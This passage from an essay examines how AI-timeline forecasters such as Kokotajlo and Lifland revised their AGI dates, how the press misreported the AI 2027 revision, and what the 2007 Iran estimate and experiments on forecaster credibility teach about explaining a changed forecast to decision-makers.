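The first row is the least certain. Kokotajlo had given a 40% chance by 2040, which the group guessed meant a median of about 2050. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. That term usually means the point after which people can no longer change how things turn out, which could come before AI matches human experts. Some of the 20-year shift in 2020 may therefore come from a difference in the question rather than a change of mind.

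The milestones in the last four rows come in a rough order. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group uses "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI.

In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029. By April, it had moved about a year and a half earlier. Comparing only the dates of his January and April forecasts gives a change of two and a half years, but those dates are for different milestones, and the gap between the milestones accounts for the other year. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for an automated coder moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

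The assumptions behind the forecasts changed too. In August, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had never made clear whether their dates allowed for a slowdown, such as one ordered by a government. Their supporting notes implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. The group decided that all its future forecasts would assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts easier to interpret, but it also excludes the main thing a government might do about AI, which is to slow it down.

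The November revision was large even when comparing forecasts for the same milestone. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Ten months earlier, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had been the end of 2030, and Lifland's had been the start of 2035.

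### The reasons they gave

Lifland's history is more useful than Kokotajlo's for judging explanations, because he gave a reason for almost every change.

| When | Lifland's median for AGI | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Agreed with another forecaster's published estimate, which concerned "transformative AI" |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests of AI models |
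| January 2024 | 2038 | "I forget exactly why", but probably faster progress than he had expected |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | "I forget why I updated", but partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the group's first model, and high scores on a test of AI research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model, with an allowance for its possible mistakes |
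| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the group's second model |

(Downlift is presumably evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down.)

The two changes whose reasons Lifland had forgotten moved his median by 15 years, about half of the total change from 2060 to 2031. In 2021 he leaned towards later dates partly because he thought that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early ones, but by mid-2024 the company of such people had helped to change his mind. They may have known things he didn't, or he may have absorbed the local opinion, and he no longer has the notes that would tell him which.

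All five of Lifland's changes between 2021 and April 2025 moved the date earlier. He may have revised too slowly, like the economic forecasters Nordhaus studied, or AI may have kept progressing faster than a reasonable person would have expected.

In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028. He said that an argument Lifland and a colleague had been developing had convinced him, and that he was probably open to it because events such as an apparent slowdown in one kind of AI training had already shaped his intuitions. This explanation was unusually careful, since most people who revise a forecast report only the argument that convinced them.

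Since the group built its second model, it has separated the model's results from its forecasters' judgement. In January 2026 Lifland forecast the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model did. He forecast top-expert-dominating AI a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Readers who disagree with either adjustment can remove it. The April update gave a numbered list of reasons, and the August update compared the new forecasts with April's.

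Better documentation didn't prevent a large surprise, though. In August the group had three methods for estimating when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up programming, and on AI companies' revenue. They gave nearly the same answer, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic described a pace of progress that was very unlikely under his version of the model. The three methods were less independent than they looked, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them, knowing what they already believed. The group conceded that it might have been subconsciously biased towards those beliefs.

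Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in autumn 2026 that AI able to improve itself fully was now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), he had earlier named creativity as the key variable and had said at the start of the year that AI had yet to show much of it. He changed his forecast after mathematical results that looked creative and a test in which an AI model beat human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results. The test didn't cover choosing which problem to study, so it measured only part of what he had said mattered. Still, readers of his earlier essay could see that he had changed his forecast for a reason he had given in advance.

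*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, shows how the same evidence can push a forecast in two directions. He thought the year's steady progress made it less likely that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, since that would probably take a breakthrough. But he saw a reasonable case that steady progress also made automation by 2033 more likely, because it suggested that the trend could be trusted. He judged this case weaker than the other evidence. If he had thought the two were about equal, his median might not have moved, even though the chances of automation before 2028 and by 2033, which matter to planners, had both changed.

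Some forecasters also change their numbers when they think harder. In a discussion of the April update from the AI Futures Project, one forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. He then looked again, without new evidence, and decided that he was close to Lifland on both milestones he had considered. He remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

### A year in the title

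When Kokotajlo began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, his median forecast was 2027. Lifland confirmed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but 2027 was his mode and the title stayed the same. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", because he and other members of the team expected things to take longer.

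The public mostly took 2027 as the scenario's forecast for AGI. In May 2025 the New York Times ran Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo, under the words "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a clarification to the introduction of *AI 2027* only on 22 November, more than seven months after publishing it. They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

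Detailed scenarios also tend to produce early dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, deciding at each step what would happen next. Suppose a story that starts in 2025 has two stages, and each stage independently has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 25% chance of taking two, and a 35% chance of taking six. A writer who chooses the most likely length for each stage will end the story in 2027, although the median end date is 2032.

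| How the writer picks a date | Date |
|---|---|
| The most likely length for each stage (one year) | 2027 |
| The median length for each stage (two years) | 2029 |
| The median of the total | 2032 |
| The mode of the total | 2032 |

Choosing the most likely next step at each point leads to 2027, but the chance that both stages take a year is only 16%. A total of seven years, with one short stage and one long one, has a 28% chance. A delay in either stage delays the whole story, and a writer who always picks the most likely next step never includes a delay. *AI 2027* reports that 2027 was close to the mode for most of its authors, so they may not have made this mistake, but readers of a gripping month-by-month account are likely to. The 2029 row also matters, because a figure of that kind caused much of the trouble in January 2026.

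Naming a year lets people check a forecast. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific story lets people work through the details even if it's unlikely to come true exactly. The group has checked the scenario against events. It first estimated that the real world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August 2026 it raised the estimate to 70–90%.

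Critics disputed the first grade. One argued on the blog Second Thoughts that AI's measured effect on research speed was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. The critic said the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in practice. A reply pointed out that AI companies' revenue, already at 80% of the predicted level, had since exceeded it. The average pace depends on which measures go into it, but both sides could look up the numbers they were arguing about, which few forecasts of the 2030s allow.

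In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues again put 2027 in a title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text they say that a superhuman AI researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down much. The title leaves out both qualifications, and people will quote it if 2028 comes without an intelligence explosion.

### The newspaper stories of January 2026

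The story began with a reply on X in November 2025, in which Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the scenario, announced the change under the heading *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*.

At the end of December the AI Futures Project released a new model, which gave later dates than the old one. The project's website showed a date for each milestone, calculated by setting every input to Lifland's median estimate (the method in the second row of the table above), with a note at the top left identifying whose estimates they were.

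The Guardian reported the change in January. The Irish Examiner carried a version of the story, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported "about a three-year delay" and gave 2034 as the new prediction for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Both articles presented the changed prediction as Kokotajlo's.

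The AI Futures Project made three complaints about the coverage. Some articles, including the Guardian's, implied that the authors had been confident that 2027 was the year. Several compared the old mode (the single most likely year) with the new model's output, and the Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. Four newspapers presented the dates on the website as Kokotajlo's, although they came from Lifland's estimates.

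The first complaint looks a little harsh on the Guardian. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of the story, the Guardian said that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate and that other members of the team expected later dates. The other two complaints are right, and the errors they identify together produced a comparison between unlike things.

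| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |
| The dates people repeated | 2027 (mode) | 2034 (superintelligence, from Lifland's estimates) | 7 years later |

(The first two rows count a bare year as the middle of that year, as the group does.)

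The press was right that the forecasters had changed their minds by a lot. The Independent's figure of three years lies between the two like-for-like changes, though nobody could have worked that out from the dates in the article. The group listed its own later medians in the same post. If it had complained only about the seven-year figure, it would have been using a reporter's mistake to hide a real delay.

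It also accepted some of the blame for the confusion between mode and median, because it hadn't reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It did not accept the criticism of the website, since the note had said clearly whose estimates were shown, but it switched to showing Kokotajlo's estimates anyway. That was sensible, because he is the author reporters quote.

Reporters also compared two different kinds of document. *AI 2027* was a story with an ending, while the new model only calculates when AI reaches certain abilities. The Independent noted that the new model gave no date for AI's domination of mankind, and TechCentral.ie wrote that the revision "sidelines" speculation about when AI might wipe out humanity. The missing date did not mean that the authors had become less worried about extinction.

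The mistake was still being repeated after it had been corrected. Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026), published on a small website on 12 October 2026, says that Kokotajlo changed his median for AGI in January "from 2027 to 2034". Neither date was his median when the corresponding forecast was made. The 2034 date was originally for superintelligence under Lifland's assumptions, but it had come to be reported as Kokotajlo's date for AGI. By October Kokotajlo had also shortened his timelines twice, so an official who relied on the article that week would have been wrong about both the size and the direction of the latest change.

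A small table of old and new medians in the December announcement might have prevented most of this. The group published one only after the articles had appeared.

### The revision of November 2026

The November revision was based mainly on METR's report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but this figure is uncertain.

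The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reported METR's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tests were. Counting only the 80% of the extra speed that METR attributed to AI reduces 1.9 to about 1.7, the factor that Lifland and colleagues used. The same calculation gives 1.08, or almost no acceleration, at the bottom of METR's wider range and about 2.5 at the top.

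Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler calculations. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, gave a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. A trend in how much Anthropic's employees say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and one in how much of the company's research AI has automated gave late 2027. Most of these calculations rely on Anthropic's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group warned that it had hurried and might have made errors, but thought they were very unlikely to affect the main conclusions.

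Kokotajlo shared the forecast with the words "I am scared, sad, and angry". Mother Jones reported that the tone had changed in a small community of people who already feared AI, but that even most of them thought extreme risks were a few years away rather than a few months. It also reported complaints about Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the missing evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needed much more and better evidence.

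The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the new dates moved in the right direction but criticised the forecasters for being late. He saw the updates as people "fixing their failure to update previously", because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. He has a point, but Anthropic was describing its own progress while competing for customers and investors, so it was reasonable to wait for an outside assessment. He also thought some people were now updating too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the AI Futures Project thought it likely.

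In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts of this kind are wrong altogether because they rest on tests with clear right answers, whereas real work is messy. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend implied.

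Naam and METR could both be right. METR measured Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests, while Naam looked at real work at two other companies and used hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't released enough detail. The forecast depends on whether faster progress on tests leads to faster research. If the tasks that tests leave out become the bottleneck, the forecast for 2027 could be wrong even if METR's measurement is accurate. Data on real tasks at Anthropic would help to resolve this.

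### Whether a moving forecast can guide policy

Officials seem to have paid attention to *AI 2027*, but little of what they reportedly said concerns the changes in its dates. According to Antena 3, Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in May 2025 while discussing competition with China over AI. In an interview quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, he was unsure about pausing AI development because China might not pause too, a concern that moving the forecast date back three years does not address.

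The only reaction to a revision was reported second-hand. Marcus wrote in November 2025 that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus had attacked the scenario from the start, so his account of Krishnan's mood calls for some caution. If he is right, Krishnan reacted to an ordinary change of forecast as if it were a broken promise, a reaction that the year in the scenario's title would encourage.

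Marcus went further, saying America had built its national policy around an idea that was never based on a sound analysis of AI. He also called such scenarios "practically marketing materials" for AI companies, which benefit if investors believe AGI is near.

A stronger case against using these forecasts doesn't assume that anyone was careless or captured. Over ten months in 2026, the forecasters' dates for comparable milestones moved by years. They had considered the evidence that moved them most very unlikely to appear, and outsiders can't inspect much of it. They can no longer explain some of their earlier changes. A minister could reasonably conclude that next year's forecast may differ from this year's as much as this year's differs from last year's, and that he shouldn't base a budget on either this year's or next year's.

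Still, a forecast that didn't move would be worse. The forecasts moved later through 2025, as progress fell behind the scenario, and earlier in 2026, as evidence of faster progress came in. The AI Futures Project had told readers to expect this, and gave its April update the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The move to later dates in 2025 also counts against Marcus's suspicion, because people who wanted only to frighten the public or help companies raise money would have had no reason to publish a delay.

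However, the group does advocate a policy. In the November post, Lifland and colleagues wrote that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the most advanced AI development. A reader who opposes a pause will wonder whether the forecast or the recommendation came first. Publishing them separately would let her judge the dates on their own.

A change in a forecast matters to an official if it would have changed a decision, but both sides argue about the change itself. Suppose a government takes five years to prepare for AGI, and would start once a forecaster gave an even chance of AGI arriving within that time. The table shows how many years away each man's median forecast for AGI was when he gave it.

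| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 3.5 years ahead | 14.5 years ahead |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| April 2025 | 3 | 6 |
| Summer 2025 | 4.5 | 8 |
| January 2026 | 5 | 9 |

A government that relied on Kokotajlo would have started in January 2024, and none of his revisions up to January 2026 would have given it reason to stop, though the last came close. One that relied on Lifland would not have started on any of these dates. The revisions that caused so much argument would have changed neither decision. The two men work at the same group and use the same model, but on every date their forecasts differed by more than any change Kokotajlo made in that period.

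If a government needed only three years to prepare, however, Kokotajlo's median would have fallen within that lead time at the end of 2024 and moved back outside it during 2025. With such a short lead time, the government could also have waited for better evidence, so the reversals would have hurt it less than it might seem.

Marcus's forecast was firmer than those he criticised. In November 2025 he wrote that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, while Kokotajlo gave 2030 as his median, with a lot of uncertainty. An official who replaced an uncertain forecast with a confident denial would have had a steadier position but no better evidence for it.

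Zvi gives officials a more useful test, arguing that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents would pass, because it is useful whether AGI is two years away or fifteen. Suspending an industry for one year might fail if the danger arrives in the third year. Officials don't need a date to decide on measures like incident reporting, but for measures like a temporary suspension, the spread of the forecasts matters more than the median.

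Another post from Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for predictions precise enough to be proved true or false, with intermediate ones along the way. The latest forecast from Lifland and colleagues includes a date and a definition, so by the start of 2028 people should be able to check it. But the forecast applies only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. If a company pauses for two months, or a government delays one model, and no superhuman researcher appears, the forecasters could say that this condition failed and their critics could say that it didn't. The forecasters could avoid that argument by stating now how long a pause would have to last, and at how many companies, to count.

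## Writing the explanation for a decision-maker

Once a forecaster has traced a change to its causes and decided to publish it, she has to explain it to someone who may spend two minutes on the page. US intelligence analysts do this as part of their job and have a written rule for it. Each experiment on the subject tests only part of such an explanation, and some of the results count against giving reasons at length.

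### The rule for US intelligence analysts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets standards for their analysis in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203. The seventh of its nine standards for analysts' work covers changed judgements. Analysts must state whether a major judgement agrees with what they published before, departs from it, or is their first on the topic. They must also make clear how "new information or different reasoning" led them to it, and avoid boilerplate. They can be brief, and in a regular product such as a daily crisis report they need to mention only the changes.

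New information and different reasoning correspond roughly to new evidence and a new method. ODNI doesn't mention corrected mistakes, changed definitions or assumptions that no longer hold. An analyst who found she had counted the same informant twice could truthfully attribute the change to "different reasoning" without telling readers she had made a mistake.

Some of the other standards also help explain a revision. Analysts must put the main message first and say what follows if a key assumption proves wrong. Where appropriate, they should name developments that would change the judgement. They must also address what their findings imply for the people who use them. According to a critique in The Cipher Brief, analysts might conclude that this last requirement is not a primary concern, because it comes fifth of the nine standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document.

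ODNI also defines probability words as ranges. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45% to 55%, and "likely" 55% to 80%. These ranges help a reader interpret a single judgement, but they can hide a revision, so an explanation of a change should include the numbers. For example, if the chance of heavy snow rises from 25% to 40%, a school that closes when the chance reaches one third should now close, even though both forecasts are "unlikely".

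According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction contained unexplained statements of confidence. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require checks on the quality of intelligence analysis. ODNI issued the first version of the rules, ICD 203, in June 2007, five months before analysts finished an estimate that reversed an important judgement about Iran.

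### The Iran estimate of 2007

A National Intelligence Estimate is a formal judgement that representatives of the intelligence agencies review line by line. In 2005, the agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007). According to *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a case study written for the CIA, the near-final draft of a new estimate in early June 2007 essentially repeated that judgement. But significant new intelligence had begun to arrive, and the team went back over its work.

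The final version, dated November, opened with the judgement, again with high confidence, that Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in autumn 2003. If so, Iran had stopped well before the agencies declared it determined to build a bomb.

The government published the key judgements on 3 December. Donald Kerr, the deputy director of national intelligence, said it did so because the agencies' understanding of Iran's capabilities had changed. FAS noted, however, that Congress had already asked for an unclassified summary. President George W. Bush called the opening "eye-popping" and later wrote that the estimate had "a big impact—and not a good one". Treverton reports that senior officials felt blindsided.

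The analysts had been careful. They had formally reviewed their sources, and the version that ODNI (2007) released included a box explaining what they meant by terms such as "we judge". Their conclusion also lasted, with senior intelligence officials repeating it many times through early 2012.

The trouble came mostly from the first sentence. The analysts explained in a footnote that by "nuclear weapons program" they meant weapon design and secret uranium work, not Iran's declared civil enrichment of uranium. But the United Nations had imposed sanctions over civil enrichment, and the Bush administration was campaigning against it. An official deciding whether to keep up the sanctions had learned little that should change his mind, yet the opening made it seem that the problem had gone away.

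The rest of the sentence, which World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons* reprinted, would have given him a better idea. In it, the analysts said that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. According to Treverton, people lost sight of both this clause and the footnote in the uproar.

The opening also made it hard to compare the new judgement with the old one. The 2005 judgement was about what Iran intended, but the first sentence in 2007 was about what Iran had done. The 2007 judgement on Iran's intentions, "we do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons", came later in the text. The change from "determined" to "we do not know" is large, but less dramatic than the change from "determined" to "halted".

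Readers of the public version also complained that they could not tell why the agencies had changed their minds. Phillips (2008), an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* that what prompted the reversal was "not known", because the summary left out the evidence. Intelligence agencies often can't publish their evidence, but they can still say whether they received new evidence or reinterpreted what they already had.

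The National Intelligence Council (2007), which produced the estimate, partly met the letter of ICD 203 by telling readers in the scope note that the estimate was an extensive re-examination of the issues in the May 2005 assessment. Treverton thinks the council should have foreseen that people would compare the two documents. He suggests that it should either have answered policymakers' broad question, how much to worry about Iran's nuclear activities, or have opened with a "flashing light warning" about what the estimate did not cover.

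A better opening might have been: "Iran is still enriching uranium, the activity that led to UN sanctions. In 2005 we judged that it was determined to build nuclear weapons. Intelligence we received this year indicates that it halted its secret weapons work in 2003, and we do not know whether it now intends to build them." The halt in weapons work did weaken the case for a military strike, so officials considering one would have been angry however the analysts had put it. But supporters of sanctions would have seen at once that the reason for the sanctions was still there.

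### What a reader already thinks of the forecaster

Bush's officials still remembered the Iraq failure when they read the Iran estimate. A reader's opinion of the forecaster's record probably affects how much any explanation can achieve. McMahon and Rholes measured this for inflation forecasts in *Building Central Bank Credibility* (2024).

The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw three years of a central bank's quarterly inflation forecasts alongside actual inflation, then forecast inflation for the next quarter. Participants then saw the bank's forecast for that quarter and could revise theirs. They earned more for accurate forecasts. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the bank's forecast. Someone who starts at 3%, sees a forecast of 2% and changes to 2.4% has given the bank's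 forecast a weight of 60%.

In the first part, 528 people saw banks whose average error stayed the same for all three years. The last column of the table shows the weight an ideal statistician would have given the bank, based on its record and the participant's stated uncertainty.

| Bank's average error (percentage points) | Weight participants gave its forecast | Ideal weight (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
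| 0.13 | 71% | 84% |
| 0.36 | 58% | 70% |
| 0.60 | 58% | 61% |
| 0.83 | 60% | 54% |
| 1.71 | 47% | 41% |

Participants trusted accurate banks more, but not by enough. When the average error grew about thirteenfold, the weight they gave the bank fell by 24 points, though it should have fallen by about 43. They gave the most accurate bank too little weight and the least accurate bank slightly too much. A forecaster with an excellent record therefore can't rely on that record alone to persuade decision-makers to accept an unexplained revision.

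Recent errors mattered far more. In the second part, 516 people each saw three banks with the same average error over three years, 0.83 points. One bank had improved over that time, one had been steady, and one had deteriorated. Participants gave the improving bank a weight of 64%, the steady bank 59%, and the deteriorating bank 11%. The researchers estimate that the last four quarters accounted for 98% of people's judgment of the deteriorating bank and about two thirds of their judgment of the improving bank.

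The figure of 11% probably exaggerates the loss of trust. The deteriorating bank had underestimated inflation in its last year, with errors averaging 1.71 points. If it then forecasts 2%, someone who has noticed the pattern might reasonably expect 3% or more. She has used the forecast, but by the researchers' measure she has ignored it. When the researchers assumed that participants corrected for each bank's average bias, the weights were 28% for the improving bank and 16% for the deteriorating one. The gap was still statistically significant, but it shrank from 53 points to about 13.

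McMahon and Rholes also looked at professional investors. Between 1997 and 2015, British government bond prices reacted more strongly to the Bank of England's inflation reports when its recent forecasts had been better than usual. The difference was clearest when the good run had lasted three quarters. The data cover only 72 reports, and those published after a good run may have differed in other ways, but the result is some reason to think that professionals also pay attention to a forecaster's recent record.

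### What an explanation recovers

The third part of the experiment tested whether a bank could regain people's trust with a short statement. The researchers showed 679 people the deteriorating bank with one of six statements. The control statement described what the Federal Reserve does and added that forecasts "are never perfect". The other five added something specific to this text. The table shows how much each raised the weight people gave the forecast compared with the control.

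| What the bank added to the control statement | Gain in weight (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| It had forecast too little inflation over the last year, and now expected inflation to fall | 30 |
| The same, blaming the pandemic, and it had done better than other forecasters | 28 |
| The same, blaming the pandemic, and it had done worse than other forecasters | 23 |
| The same, blaming its own low interest rates, and it had done better than other forecasters | 21 |
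| The same, blaming its own low interest rates, and it had done worse than other forecasters | 21 |

The two sentences in the first row did as well as any of the longer statements. The differences between the five statements could be due to chance, so the researchers detected no benefit from explaining the cause of the errors. It also didn't matter whether the bank blamed events or itself.

In the main results, the banks that admitted to doing worse than other forecasters had gains of 21 and 23 points. The paper's introduction says this admission eliminated the gain, but that happens only in the analysis that corrects for bias.

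McMahon and Rholes say the two sentences add no new information, since participants could already see the errors and the new forecast on a chart. They suggest that people take in a forecast better when they also read it in words. But in the first sentence, the bank also admits that it was wrong and says in which direction. The experiment can't separate the effect of this admission from the effect of restating the forecast, so a forecaster who wants the benefit should include both.

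No statement fully restored the bank's credibility. In the second part, the steady bank had a weight of 59% and the deteriorating bank 11%, a gap of 47 points before rounding. The best statement raised the bank's weight by 30 points. People who read the control statement gave the bank less weight than people in the earlier part who had read nothing, so some of that gain only made up for this difference. The comparison between the two parts is rough, but it suggests that a paragraph of generalities about uncertainty can be worse than saying nothing, so ODNI's ban on boilerplate looks sensible.

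In a summary for policymakers, McMahon and Rholes advise central banks to explain their past errors as well as restate their outlook. Their results support restating the outlook and admitting the error, but don't show that explaining the cause helps. Participants in the experiment had no use for a cause, because they made one forecast and had no further dealings with the bank. A minister deciding whether to start a programme needs to know what caused a revision in order to judge what could reverse it.

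### Admitting a mistake

Forecasters may worry that admitting a mistake will make them look incompetent. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) tested whether a similar worry among researchers is justified. Participants in two German studies read fictional interviews with a psychologist about his earlier work and rated him on six-point scales.

In the first study, with 337 people, the psychologist said either that he now doubted his old findings because of weaknesses in his old study, or that he had no doubts. People who read the admission rated his integrity and goodwill higher, and his expertise no lower. Admitting doubt could have raised the ratings, or denying it could have lowered them, so the researchers added a version to the second study in which he didn't mention doubts.

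| Average rating of the psychologist (six-point scale) | Denied any doubt | Said nothing about doubt | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of his future work | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

Denying doubt lowered all three ratings, while expressing it made no significant difference compared with saying nothing. In a separate interview, another psychologist who promised to adopt reforms meant to make findings more reliable scored higher than one who was undecided, and one who refused scored lower on integrity and credibility. In the first study, promising many reforms rather than a few had made no difference.

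The results are encouraging, but the admission was mild. The psychologist doubted an old study about the best size for a group, and nobody in the story had relied on it. He said he doubted it in light of his current knowledge of methods, which suggests that he had become more expert. Altenmüller and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Hendriks and colleagues, in which a science blogger admitted overstating a result in a post. Readers thought the blogger more honest but less expert. A forecaster who admits a careless slip should probably expect the same reaction.

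The samples also limit what the studies can show. The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists and social networks, and nine in ten participants in the second study were university students or graduates. The first study excluded 184 of the 521 people who finished it, most of them because they had misunderstood what the psychologist said about his doubts or his plans. Its results may therefore not hold for a forecaster, who can't exclude readers who misunderstand her.

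The safest way for a forecaster to report a mistake is to state it, say how much it affected the forecast, and explain what she has changed as a result. She could write, "In April we counted one laboratory's results twice. Without that mistake we would have put the chance at 33%, not 30%. A second analyst now checks our data before we publish."

### A model briefing

Suppose a forecaster's median date for a new technology has moved from 2034 to 2031. A bridge calculation attributes 2.75 years of the change to new evidence and 0.25 to a new method. The chance that the technology arrives by the end of 2030 has gone from 30% to 45%. To make the example concrete, let the technology be a computer that can forge the digital signatures a ministry uses to approve payments. The ministry will open a new payment system, which will be safe from forgery, at the end of 2030. Until then, it could replace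 the signatures on two kinds of payment, and either replacement would avert a loss of $10 million. The forecaster might send the deputy minister this:

> On your department's figures, it is now worth replacing the digital signatures on supplier payments, at a cost of $4 million, but still not those on grant payments, at $6 million. Each job would prevent a loss of about $10 million if a computer that can forge the signatures exists before the new payment system opens at the end of 2030. We put the chance of that at 45%, up from 30% in April. The supplier job pays for itself above 40% and the grant job above 60%. Our median date for the computer has moved from 2034 to 2031. About two years and nine months of that change comes from new evidence, mainly tests in June in which two prototypes made far fewer errors than we expected. The other three months come from a new method that gives recent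 results more weight. The old method would put the chance at 41%, which still justifies the supplier job. We are forecasting the same computer as in April and still assume that no government will restrict the research, and your costs and the 2030 deadline haven't changed. Two laboratories will repeat the tests in March. We expect to raise the chance to about 55% if the results hold up and lower it to about 35% if they don't, and we think the two are equally likely. Neither would make the grant job worth starting. The contractor's offer on the supplier job ends in November, so you will have to decide before the results arrive. If you start and we then lower the chance to 35%, the job will still be worth finishing, because you will already have spent half the money.

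### Why it is written this way

The decision comes first because the deputy minister may read nothing else. The Iran estimate went wrong in its opening, which seemed to answer a question about sanctions that the analysts had not addressed. The briefing's first paragraph covers both the job that has become worthwhile and the one that hasn't. If it left out the second job, he might take an earlier date as a reason to replace everything.

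One objection is that a forecaster who opens with a decision is giving policy advice. ODNI forbids analysts to shape their judgements to support a policy, and a reader who suspects the forecaster of doing so will stop trusting the number. She includes the phrase "on your department's figures" to make clear that the ministry supplied the costs and the loss, and that she supplied only the probability. If the deputy minister thinks the loss would be $8 million, he can work out that the supplier job is now worth starting only if the probability is at least 50%, and that the forecast is below that.

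The briefing puts the old and new chances side by side, and both refer to the same event by the same deadline. Confusion over AI 2027 spread partly because reporters compared a most likely year with a median. The briefing also compares the old and new median dates, since the deputy minister may remember 2034 from April, but only after giving the chance that matters for the decision.

In the bridge, the new method accounts for only three months of the change, although the median would have been 2032 without it. A sceptical adviser who found this out might think the forecaster had played down the new method. The forecaster therefore gives the old method's estimate of the chance that matters, 41%, which shows that the supplier job would be worth starting even by the old method, though only just.

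She does not write that she has full confidence in the April forecast. In the second German study, people rated the psychologist lower on every measure when he denied having any doubt than when he said nothing about it. She also doesn't apologise, because she found no mistake. If she had found one, she would put the three sentences about the laboratory directly after the 30%, so that the deputy minister could see which part of the change was a correction.

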